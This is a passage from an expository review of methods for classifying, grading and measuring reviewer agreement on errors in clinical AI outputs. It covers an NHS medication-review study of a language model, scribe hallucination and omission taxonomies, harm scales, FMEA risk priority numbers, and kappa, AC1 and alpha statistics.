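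The researchers first looked for correct answers in the records. Within three months, 30.8% of medications changed after medication reviews that GPs had coded as finding a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. The researchers couldn't tell from the records which patients had a problem, so they needed an expert to judge.

They drew 300 patients from a test set of 200,000, in three groups of 100:

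- patients who met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are rules for spotting risky prescriptions, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma
- patients who met none of the indicators but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their GP
- other patients who met none of the indicators, half of whom the model had flagged as needing action and half of whom it had not

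The researchers removed 23 patients because of problems with the data. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then reviewed the other 277, and the researchers assessed the model at three levels. They first checked whether it had flagged a patient who had a problem. If it had, they checked whether it had identified the right problems. If it had identified them all, they checked whether the proposed action was right.

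| Patients assessed | Correct result | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 206 with a problem | Model flagged the patient | 206 (100%) |
| The same 206 | Model identified all the problems correctly | 121 (58.7%) |
| Those 121 | Model proposed the right action | 71 (58.7%) |
| 71 without a problem | Model flagged nothing | 59 (83.1%) |
| All 277 | Everything was right | 130 (46.9%) |

The model therefore had a sensitivity of 100% but handled fewer than half of the patients fully correctly. Sensitivity was measured per patient, not per problem, so a patient with three medication problems counted as detected even if the model found only one. For 28 patients, everything the model flagged was right but it missed something else.

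The 46.9% does not estimate how the model would do on an ordinary GP's list, because the sample favoured complicated patients. About 74% of them had a problem, compared with an estimated 42% of patients who met none of the indicators. The model's average score, calculated from the clinician's judgements on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for patients on up to four medications and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so it would probably have done better on a random sample.

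### Five failure reasons

The researchers reviewed every case with an error, developed themes as they went, and coded 178 failures in 148 patients. They sorted these into five failure reasons, each containing several failure modes:

| Failure reason | Failures | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in uncertainty | 51 | Acted when it should have sought more information, or missed a specific safety concern |
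| Protocol vs patient gap | 49 | Followed a guideline without adjusting for the individual |
| Protocol vs practice gap | 30 | Misunderstood how UK healthcare works |
| Coherent but factually incorrect | 25 | Reasoned sensibly from a false fact, such as the wrong ingredients for a drug |
| Process blindness | 23 | Chose the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping a drug that needs tapering |

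One vignette concerns an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, coronary heart disease, kidney disease and frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model recommended restarting all four. The reviewer judged that this might suit a younger, stronger patient, but that stopping the drugs had been appropriate end-of-life planning. The team classified the failure as a gap between protocol and patient. They counted distinct patterns of failure in each patient rather than individual recommendations, so the four bad recommendations appear to count as one failure.

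In another vignette, a 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug. The model treated this as an accidental duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet. She was meant to take both, because her intended dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet provides that. This error falls into the category of gaps between protocol and practice.

Normand and colleagues emphasise that only 25 failures were factual, while the other 153 were failures to apply knowledge in context. They conclude that giving models more medical knowledge would not fix most of the problems.

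The ratio depends on where the boundaries between categories fall. One patient was taking apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the model advised a lower dose because of a kidney test result. The guideline requires a further criterion, such as being over 80, which the patient did not meet. The team coded this as applying a threshold too rigidly, but could equally have coded it as a factual error about the guideline. In another case, the model recommended a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which does not exist, and the team coded this as a misunderstanding of practice.

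The overconfidence category also contains nine cases in which the model missed a safety concern, such as a patient on methotrexate who was not taking folic acid. These look more like omissions than overconfidence, and they may be cases that would usually go into a residual class, which this taxonomy does not have. If all nine were counted as gaps in knowledge, the ratio of contextual failures to knowledge gaps would fall from six to one to about four to one. Contextual failures would still be the majority, so the broad finding would hold, but the coding does not support a figure as precise as "six to one".

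Two of the contextual categories, overconfidence and process blindness, also overlap. In 12 of the 23 cases of process blindness, the model failed to gather information before acting, which is also the main failure under overconfidence. Moving those 12 cases would raise the count for overconfidence from 51 to 63 and lower the count for process blindness from 23 to 11.

### What caused the failures

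The instructions to the model cast doubt on some of these failure reasons. The researchers attribute errors like the one about ramipril to a lack of knowledge about UK prescribing, but the model made that error even though they had told it in the prompt that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that no single tablet provides.

The prompt may also have contributed to the apparent overconfidence, as Normand and colleagues acknowledge. It required specific actions and ruled out vague advice or a referral that didn't say what needed to happen. Of the 51 failures in that category, 42 involved acting too early. The prompt also included "Stop verapamil immediately" in a model answer, for a patient who was also taking a beta-blocker. The only failure that the reviewer graded as potentially severe was the same advice, given to a patient who may have needed verapamil to control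 her heart rate. The example is a plausible contributor to that error, though it may not have caused it, because the patient had heart failure, in which verapamil is a recognised danger.

Changing the prompt and running the same patients again would test these explanations. If the early actions became rare once the model could ask for information, "overconfidence" would be a poor name for what went wrong. The researchers had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data, so they had little time to explore this.

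### One reviewer, coded records and an older model

A single clinician judged all 277 patients, and data access rules made it hard to add others. Judgement clearly mattered, because the clinician disagreed that the flagged problem needed action in 22 of the 73 patients who met a correctly programmed safety indicator. The clinician may have been right every time, since the indicators are simple rules, but another expert might have agreed with them more often.

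The records were also incomplete. They contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no clinical notes or complete hospital records. One woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her GP record, and the model recommended starting it urgently. She must already have been getting insulin from somewhere, probably a hospital clinic, because people with type 1 diabetes can't live without it. A good clinician would have worked this out, so the model did fail, but a fuller record would have prevented the mistake.

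The reviewer saw the same information as the model. The record of the 80-year-old woman showed that she had stopped four drugs, but a coded record would not normally contain the conversation that led her to stop, so the reviewer, like the model, was probably inferring the reason.

The model is now more than a year old and well behind current ones. It had no access to drug references and answered in a single pass. The team also ran three other models, which all scored lower, but they used an automated score for this comparison and did not sort those models' failures into the five reasons. The counts of 51, 49, 30, 25 and 23 therefore come from one set of answers by one model with one prompt, and the model's output varied a great deal between runs. When the team ran it ten times per patient, results were highly consistent for only 14% of patients.

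### Does the anchoring estimate measure anchoring?

The clinician saw the model's answer before giving a verdict, which can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion one has already seen. Normand and colleagues used the repeated runs to estimate how much anchoring had affected the results.

When the model had flagged a patient initially, it flagged the same patient in 96.4% of later runs. When it had not, it left the patient unflagged in 62.9%. The researchers applied these rates to the 206 patients with a problem and the 71 without:

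$$\frac{206 \times 0.964 + 71 \times 0.629}{277} = 87.8\%$$

They treated 87.8% as the highest accuracy that such an inconsistent model could achieve. But for 95.7% of patients, the clinician had agreed with the model about whether there was a problem. They interpreted the 7.9-percentage-point difference as the minimum effect of anchoring.

However, a model's consistency does not set a ceiling on its accuracy. Imagine 50 patients who need a change in medication and 50 who don't, and a model that has a 90% chance of being right about each of them. A perfect clinician who never saw the model's answers would agree with it about 90 of the 100 patients. Two runs of the model agree when both are right or both are wrong:

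$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The researchers' method would put this model's ceiling at 82%, and therefore its anchoring effect at eight points, even though there was no anchoring.

A better test would compare the answers the clinician saw with fresh answers about the same patients. If the model's answers had not influenced the clinician, both sets should match the clinician's verdicts about equally often. As a rough estimate from the published rates, a fresh run would flag about 22 of the 59 patients the model originally left unflagged, although the clinician had agreed with the model about all 59. It would also drop about eight of the 218 original flags. The fresh run would then match the clinician's verdicts for 85% to 91% of patients, depending on whether those eight flags were correct or false alarms.

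The original answers matched 95.7%, 5 to 11 points more. So the verdicts probably leaned towards the answers on the screen, even though the published calculation doesn't show it. The team had chosen 100 of the patients based on the model's answers, which could also affect the comparison, but probably not by much, because they took equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients and the natural split was close to equal.

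Leaning towards the model is sometimes right, because a flag can draw a clinician's attention to a real problem that they would otherwise have missed. To tell this help from bias, the clinician would need to judge some patients before seeing the model's answer.

### Other ways to organise the categories

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, by Hose, Handley and colleagues, first sorts errors by whether they arise in what goes into a system or in what comes out, then lists specific types under each. This helps in deciding where to look for a fix, because a better model may not help if it receives the wrong information.

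Hose and colleagues tried the scheme on chatbot answers to 27 medical queries from patients, which contained 45 errors, and on a scribe's notes from 11 simulated visits, which contained 66. Omissions were the most common type in both, making up 42% of the chatbot's errors and 83% of the scribe's. The scribe figures match those for one of the products in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, so the two papers probably describe the same notes. Hose and colleagues present the results as a demonstration for output errors, so the input half of the scheme has less support.

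Two of the output types that Biro and colleagues use overlap because of how they are worded. An addition is inappropriate or irrelevant information that the model adds. Irrelevant or misplaced text is output that is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context. A true but irrelevant sentence about an old steroid injection could fit both definitions. A rule that additions must be absent from the conversation would settle which one applies.

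Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, built their scheme around the sentence. All of them worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe. On their reviewing platform, CREOLA, doctors checked every sentence of a note against the transcript for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The team divided hallucinations into four types:

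- fabrication, where the note contains information that the transcript lacks
- negation, where the note denies a clinically relevant fact
- causality, where the model guesses the cause of a condition
- contextual, where the model mixes unrelated topics

They sorted omissions by subject instead, into current problems, background history (which includes allergies), and information and plans. An error of any type was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

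The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Comparing these percentages understates how much more common omissions were, because the omission rate is calculated over transcripts, which are much longer than notes. The 450 notes averaged about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each, a ratio of nine to one. Hallucinations were more often major (44%, compared with 16.7% of omissions), but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

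These totals combine 18 experiments, mostly on mock consultations, in which the team tried different prompts and methods with GPT-4, so they don't give the error rate of any one product. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and in another the model revised a deliberately bad note. The sentence-level scheme was most useful for comparing prompts. For example, when the team had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 across 25 notes.

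### When an addition is not an error

A rule that counts anything not in the source as a hallucination works for a clinical note, but not for a document that explains the source to a patient. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, where they used language models at a German cancer centre to turn a molecular tumour board's technical reports into plain German. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend treatment based on the genetics of a patient's cancer. A good plain-language version has to add explanations that the original report leaves out, such as what a biomarker is.

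Their scheme describes each error by type, scope and severity. The type is factual error, omission, noise (unnecessary or misleading content) or language error. The scope is internal if the error concerns the tumour board's report and external if it concerns general medical knowledge. The severity is minor, major or critical, with critical reserved for errors that could harm the patient. For example, a wrong explanation of a biomarker is an external factual error, and a missing one is an external omission.

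The reviewers had more thorough training than reviewers in most studies. Seven cancer specialists attended an online session, received written definitions with worked examples, and practised on five documents from outside the study. While reviewing, they used an on-screen decision tree to choose categories. They found 253 errors, in 16% of the paragraphs they annotated.

Their comments also revealed one cause of errors. The researchers had tested two prompts, one of which included a sample of an expert's writing for each section. With that prompt, the model sometimes copied content from the sample into another patient's document, including a drug the patient should not have had. The reviewers marked 18 critical errors of this kind across six documents. This cause is much better supported than "overconfidence" because anyone can compare the sample with the output and see where the drug came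 from.

When the prompt included samples, 10 of 25 documents contained a critical error, and 5 of 25 did without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the copied text leaves little doubt that the samples caused some of the errors. The prompt with samples had scored higher on automatic measures of similarity to expert writing.

### Scales for grading harm

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses five degrees of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has a more detailed index for medication errors, with nine categories from A to I. It also records whether the error reached the patient. The dropped penicillin allergy could end up almost anywhere on either scale:

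| What happens next | WHO degree | NCC MERP category |
|---|---|---|
| The GP notices and types the allergy back in | None | B: did not reach the patient |
| A colleague prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient takes it without a reaction | None | C: reached the patient, no harm |
| The patient gets an itchy rash and needs an antihistamine | Mild | E: temporary harm that needed treatment |
| The patient spends two nights in hospital with a reaction | Moderate | F: temporary harm that needed hospital care |
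| The patient stops breathing, and paramedics revive her | Severe | H: needed an intervention to sustain life |
| The patient dies | Death | I: death |

The remaining categories cover circumstances that could lead to an error (A), errors after which the patient needed monitoring or help to avoid harm (D), and permanent harm (G). The WHO scale gives the same grade whether the GP catches the error or the patient takes the amoxicillin and is unharmed. The NCC MERP index grades these cases differently, which matters to anyone studying whether clinicians catch a scribe's mistakes.

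Neither scale fits an output that nobody used. Normand and colleagues adapted the WHO degrees by asking what would probably happen if someone followed the model's advice without further review. The reviewing clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, moderate harm in 7.5% and severe harm in one case. The paper describes these as grades for each of the 178 failures, but the percentages match a total of 147, split into 71, 64, 11 and 1. That is also the number of patients whose review was not fully correct. The grades therefore seem to be for patients, so a lesser failure could be hidden if the same patient had a more serious one.

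The researchers also warn against being too reassured by the results, because the same kind of reasoning error could do more damage in an emergency department. Medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, where there is often time to notice a mistake.

### Multiplying ranks

Harm grades don't show which failure to fix first, because a severe failure may be very rare. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis combine severity with two other ratings. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, have developed a version for AI-generated clinical content. In the usual form of the method, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

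$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detectability}$$

Suppose a team rates a scribe's omitted allergies 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, because a doctor is unlikely to notice a missing entry. Multiplying the ratings gives 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. The team rates misspelled drug names 3, 8 and 6, which also gives 144. The method therefore gives both failures equal priority, although an omitted allergy could kill someone and a misspelled drug name is mostly a nuisance.

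The deeper problem is that multiplication treats the ratings as quantities when they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that, as a result, only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and they bunch together at the low end. The same small change in a rating can also move some scores much more than others. If the team in the example raised both severity ratings by one point, the score for omitted allergies would rise by 16 and the score for misspellings by 48.

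The same difficulty arises whenever someone adds up severity ratings. Draper and colleagues calculated two totals for each scribe from their doctors' ratings of 1 to 5. One simply added the ratings. The other used an exponential formula that gives much more weight to serious errors:

$$I_e = e^{w} - e$$

Here *w* is the average rating. A fatal error (5) counts as much as two and a half negligible errors (2) in the simple total, but as much as 31 negligible errors in the exponential total. If one scribe makes ten negligible errors and another makes a single fatal one, their simple totals are 20 and 5, so the scribe with the fatal error looks better. Their exponential totals are about 47 and 146, so the same scribe looks worse. The doctors' ratings are the same under both totals, and only the assumed distance between the ranks differs. Draper and colleagues sensibly published both totals, because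 a ranking of products that holds under both is more trustworthy.

Thresholds for action vary too. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of the method in hospital care for children, lists studies that called failures high-risk at scores above 65, above 150 and above 212.5. The study that used 65 rated severity only up to 5, so its maximum possible score also differed.

Asgari and colleagues avoid multiplication by using a grid, with likelihood on one side and consequences on the other. Someone still has to decide how much risk each square represents, but readers can see that decision and dispute it. Another weakness is that each likelihood rating comes from an experiment with only 25 notes, which is too few to show that an error occurs less than 1% of the time, as the lowest band requires. By the sampling formula given earlier, a failure that never appears in 25 notes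 could still occur in up to about 11% of notes.

Reporting severity and frequency separately is enough for most purposes. A team can then deal with potentially fatal failures first and rank the rest by frequency.

### Harm that happened and harm that reviewers imagine

Most harm grades in studies of AI outputs are predictions. In the live pilot that used four fixed error types, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, covers what appears to be the same pilot and reports that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have led to serious or imminent harm.

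That is about 19 notes, but it does not mean that 19 patients were in serious danger. Before an error in a draft hurts anyone, the physician has to miss it, someone has to act on it, and the patient has to be vulnerable to it. Suppose, with invented rates, that physicians correct 90% of such errors, someone acts on a tenth of the rest, and a fifth of those patients come to harm. The scribe would then seriously harm about one patient in every 9,400 notes. A pilot of 7,545 notes could easily pass without any harm, even though the scribe would be dangerous in a health service that produces millions of notes.

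People who imagine consequences also tend to imagine bad ones. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to rate possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, then compared the ratings with incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams mostly gave severities between 5 and 7 out of 10, and rated three failures 8, meaning major injury. People who had reported similar incidents had recorded no harm or minor harm. The researchers suggest that the people reporting incidents had seen what happened to the patient, while the teams may have assumed the worst. But the comparison included only 13 incidents, and a failure that seriously injures one patient in a hundred would probably look harmless in a sample of that size.

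Grades based on the harm reviewers imagine are a reasonable guide to what to fix, because whether a particular patient escapes injury is partly luck. Only grades based on observed harm can show what a system has done to patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, recorded both. When reviewers judged that the model had given unsafe advice, they noted the type of risk, such as a wrong diagnosis or medication, and separately whether follow-up data showed that the patient had been harmed.

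## How far reviewers agree on the same outputs

One clinician made every judgment in the NHS medication-review study, so nobody knows how often a second clinician would have disagreed. To find out, a team needs at least two people to judge the same outputs without seeing each other's answers.

### Three ways to disagree

Suppose two doctors check the draft note that left out the penicillin reaction. One may notice the omission while the other misses it. If both notice it, one may classify it as an omitted allergy and the other as an incomplete history. If they choose the same category, one may rate the potential harm as moderate and the other as severe. Reviewers can agree often on one of these judgments and rarely on another, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which judgment it measures.

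Agreement on categories is easy to overrate, because people can only classify failures that somebody has already found. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the two reviewers classified only what the residents had reported, so even close agreement between them could not show whether other residents would have found the same errors.

*CARE* (2026), a paper on catching errors in medical summaries, measured how closely pairs of clinicians agreed on which sentences to mark. It used the F1 score, which here is twice the number of sentences both clinicians marked, divided by their total number of marks. A score of 1 means they marked exactly the same sentences. For omissions, pairs scored 0.85 on summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 on consultation notes. For hallucinations, they scored between 0.44 and 0.80, but each clinician marked only 2 to 32 sentences per dataset, so a few marks could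 change the score a lot.

The agreement scores for omissions are fairly high, probably because clinicians had to judge every source sentence and so were less likely to overlook one. An omission was a source sentence that a clinician labelled as important and not covered by the summary.

Reviewers overlap much less when they can write whatever they like. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. The overlap between pairs of human reviewers was 3.1%, compared with 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers. On another of the study's measures, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that a second human had raised. Criticisms that only one reviewer raised weren't necessarily wrong, since editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise.

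### Correcting for chance

When reviewers give a yes-or-no verdict on every output, the simplest measure is the share of outputs on which they match. Imagine that two doctors each check the same 100 notes for failures:

| | Doctor B flags the note | Doctor B clears the note |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A flags the note** | 2 | 4 |
| **Doctor A clears the note** | 4 | 90 |

The two doctors agreed on 92 of the 100 notes. But each flagged only six, and they would have agreed on about 89 if each had picked six at random.

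Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. To calculate *p*ₑ, kappa takes the rate at which each reviewer flags notes and assumes that the two verdicts are unrelated:

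$$p_e = 0.06 \times 0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.94 = 0.887 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} = 0.29$$

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same overall form but a different estimate of chance. For two categories, with π as the average share of notes that the reviewers flag, the calculation is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.113 \qquad AC_1 = \frac{0.92 - 0.113}{1 - 0.113} = 0.91$$

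On a widely used scale for describing kappa values, the kappa of 0.29 is "fair" and the AC1 of 0.91 is "almost perfect", although both describe the same 100 notes. Kappa's formula allows for any verdict being a guess, so it discounts most of the doctors' agreement on the 90 notes they both cleared. Gwet assumed that people guess only on the hard cases, so AC1 counts most of that agreement as real.

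Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that reviewers showed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of reviewers and allowing for missing verdicts. It can also count a large disagreement as worse than a small one, which is useful for harm grades, where "none" against "death" is a more serious mismatch than "mild" against "moderate". By convention, researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Alpha doesn't avoid the problem with rare failures, though. For the two doctors it is 0.29, the same as kappa.

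### What rare failures do to the statistics

If the doctors had still disagreed on eight notes but had both flagged 46 and both cleared 46, kappa and AC1 would each have been 0.84. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which examined whether unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes carried over into later summaries, found a similar pattern. Human evaluators agreed on 22 of 24 pairs (91.7%), with a kappa of 0.83. The raw agreement is almost the same as the two doctors', but kappa is nearly three times as high.

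In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, two AI reviewers agreed on 86.2% of 5,898 suspected errors. Both rejected most of them, so much of that agreement could have occurred by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44.

One way around the problem is to judge larger units. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of AI-written mental health histories, compared an automated judge with a human annotator on whether each summary contained any error. With 35% of summaries counted as containing an error, kappa and AC1 no longer diverged. But two reviewers can agree that a summary contains an error while thinking of different errors.

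AC1 can be high even when reviewers share no findings. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which clinicians label five out of 100 notes as unsafe and an AI judge labels a different five. They agree that 90 notes are safe, but they don't agree on any unsafe note. Kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance, but AC1 is 0.89. The same arithmetic applies to two doctors.

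When failures are rare, a single changed judgment can shift kappa a lot. If doctor A had flagged one of the four notes that only doctor B flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42.

For these reasons, the four counts in the table are more informative than any coefficient. They show, for instance, that when one doctor flagged a note, the other had flagged it only a third of the time. They also allow a rough estimate of how many failures both doctors missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Doctor B found two of the six notes that doctor A flagged. If B finds a third of all failures, B's six flags imply about 18 failing notes:

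$$\frac{6 \times 6}{2} = 18$$

The two doctors flagged ten notes between them, so both would have missed about eight failing notes. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two notes that both doctors flagged. It is too high if some flags were false alarms, and too low if both doctors tended to catch the same obvious failures.

In the peer-review study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the correctness, significance and evidence of 2,960 criticisms written by humans and AI systems. When two scientists judged the same criticisms, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81. For a yes-or-no verdict, these three figures are consistent if each scientist gave the more common answer about 90% of the time. In that case, when one scientist gave the less common answer, the other agreed only about 20% of the time.

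The scientists probably marked criticisms as incorrect less often than correct. If so, the study's comparison of human and AI reviewers is more reliable than its list of AI reviewers' weaknesses. Random disagreement tends to obscure a difference between two groups rather than create one. The list has 16 recurring weaknesses, three of which accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms. A second set of scientists might have marked substantially different criticisms as incorrect, which could have changed how the weaknesses ranked.

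### Agreement about errors in AI outputs

Psychiatric notes are a hard test of reviewer agreement because small changes in wording can matter. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 63 notes from a German outpatient service in language suited to patients. Three psychiatrists compared the rewrites with the originals and grouped the errors into five categories. When they independently coded a subset of the notes, their agreement (alpha) was 0.64, just under the threshold for tentative conclusions.

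Reviewers might disagree about how serious some of the errors are. For example, one original note said "No suicidality", and the model wrote that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". The researchers counted this as a serious misinterpretation because suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour. Another psychiatrist might consider it an acceptable simplification for a patient.

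The 0.64 may also overstate how reliably reviewers can apply the categories. The three psychiatrists who did the coding had also evaluated the model's drafts while developing the prompt, so they had months of shared experience with this kind of output. Psychiatrists with only the coding guide would probably have agreed less.

Reviewers agree more when the question is simpler. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 39 symptoms and related problems from interviews with 101 cancer patients, and compared the ratings with those of the psychiatrists who had done the interviews. One psychiatrist reviewed the 904 cases in which the model and the interviewer disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. The reviewer decided whether the patient's words were ambiguous or the model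 had definitely made an error, and assigned each definite error one of eight causes. An independent reviewer repeated the first decision for 150 cases, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.82.

That figure covers only the split between ambiguous and definite, so it isn't evidence that people can tell the eight causes apart. Some of them look hard to separate. "Construct misclassification" means matching what the patient said to the wrong symptom, while "other information" means using evidence from the wrong symptom's part of the interview. A reviewer who sees only the model's rating and its short rationale may have to guess which happened. Failure reasons generally have this problem, which is a good reason to measure agreement on them separately from agreement on failure modes.

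Merging categories can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose two people sort 100 failures into the five reasons from the NHS study and agree on 60. If 20 of the mismatches are between overconfidence and process blindness, the two categories that overlap most, merging them raises agreement to 80. The merge is worthwhile only if nobody needed to tell the two apart.

Agreement varies widely even when reviewers only have to confirm errors that someone else has flagged, rather than find the errors themselves. Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Fox and colleagues report an AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.24. For yes-or-no verdicts, AC1 never puts chance agreement above 50%, so a typical pair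 of clinicians agreed at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

Yet in Fox and colleagues' own audit, two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 suspected errors they judged. They looked at different samples, so there is no agreement statistic, and the researchers acknowledge that either the errors were real or clinicians tend to accept what they are asked to check. The choice of items probably also explains part of the contrast. All 46 had either survived a panel's attempts to refute them or come from the candidates the panel considered important, so few may have been borderline.

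An audit of 124 urology consultations had a result closer to Bergman's. In *Auditing what was said* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026), three academic urologists used the same transcripts and guidelines to judge which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the urologists reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

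Reviewers seem to agree least about harm. *Large language models in healthcare information research* (Tayyar Madabushi and Jones, 2024) discusses a study by Andrikyan and colleagues of Microsoft Copilot's answers to patients' questions about medicines. Seven experts rated how likely the answers were to cause harm and how severe the harm could be. In 22% of their ratings, the experts judged that following the advice could lead to death or severe harm, but inter-rater reliability was only 0.19 to 0.20.

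The sample may partly explain the low score. The experts saw 20 of 500 answers, chosen because they were inaccurate, incomplete or potentially unsafe. Reliability coefficients fall when items are similar, because the differences between raters are then large relative to the differences between items. The same experts' coefficient would probably have been higher on a mixture of good and bad answers. Even so, these 20 were the answers on which a judgement of harm mattered most.

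Severity can be easier to agree on. In the Korean study, a second psychiatrist re-rated each symptom from 0 to 3 in 30 of the interviews, and agreement was 0.91 on the intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists were rating symptoms the patient described in the interview, whereas the experts on medicines had to imagine what a stranger might do with bad advice.

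Scores for the overall quality of a note can be almost useless. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two people rated 220 emergency department notes with the PDQI-9, a standard scale for clinical documentation. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, so one person's score was almost no help in predicting the other's.

### Record review and aviation

Hospitals faced these difficulties before language models existed, because they have long asked doctors to judge from the records of patients who died whether better care would have saved them. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 physicians carry out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers,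 similar to that in earlier studies.

Low reliability made the counts of preventable deaths too high as well as imprecise. When most deaths are not preventable and reviewers vary a lot, many of the highest ratings come from one unusually critical reviewer, and a second reviewer of the same record would usually give a lower rating. Hayward and Hofer corrected for this and also asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived. They estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5% of the patients at least three more months in good cognitive health. Much of the drop from the uncorrected count comes from the stricter question, so it does not measure the effect of disagreement alone. But the same inflation could affect any study in which one clinician picks out the rare AI outputs that could kill someone.

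Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe similar disagreement in peer review. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, separate committees reviewed the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Aviation accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to sort causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers that had measured its reliability. Most reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher when coders had more training and used the original framework with few changes. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they had an interest in the result.

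Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, got much worse results with a version of HFACS that the Australian Defence Force had adapted. They tested it at an air traffic control unit, with the kind of people who would have to use it. Coders often disagreed about the same incident, and individuals were inconsistent when they recoded incidents months later. Agreement was low for both the broad and the detailed categories.

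The two papers are compatible, because a classification can work well for trained specialists and badly for the staff who later use it. Fitts and Jones's categories for cockpit errors applied unevenly to other machines, and HFACS seems to have had similar trouble with other users. A hospital that adopts a published taxonomy of scribe errors should therefore test how well its own reviewers agree when using it, rather than assume the published level of agreement will hold.

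### When the people who wrote the codebook test it

Software researchers have reported some of the highest agreement for any taxonomy of AI failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language models work together, such as one that writes code and another that checks it. They read about 150 traces and developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three groups, including repeating a completed step, failing to ask for clarification, and stopping too early. They reported a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between reviewers.

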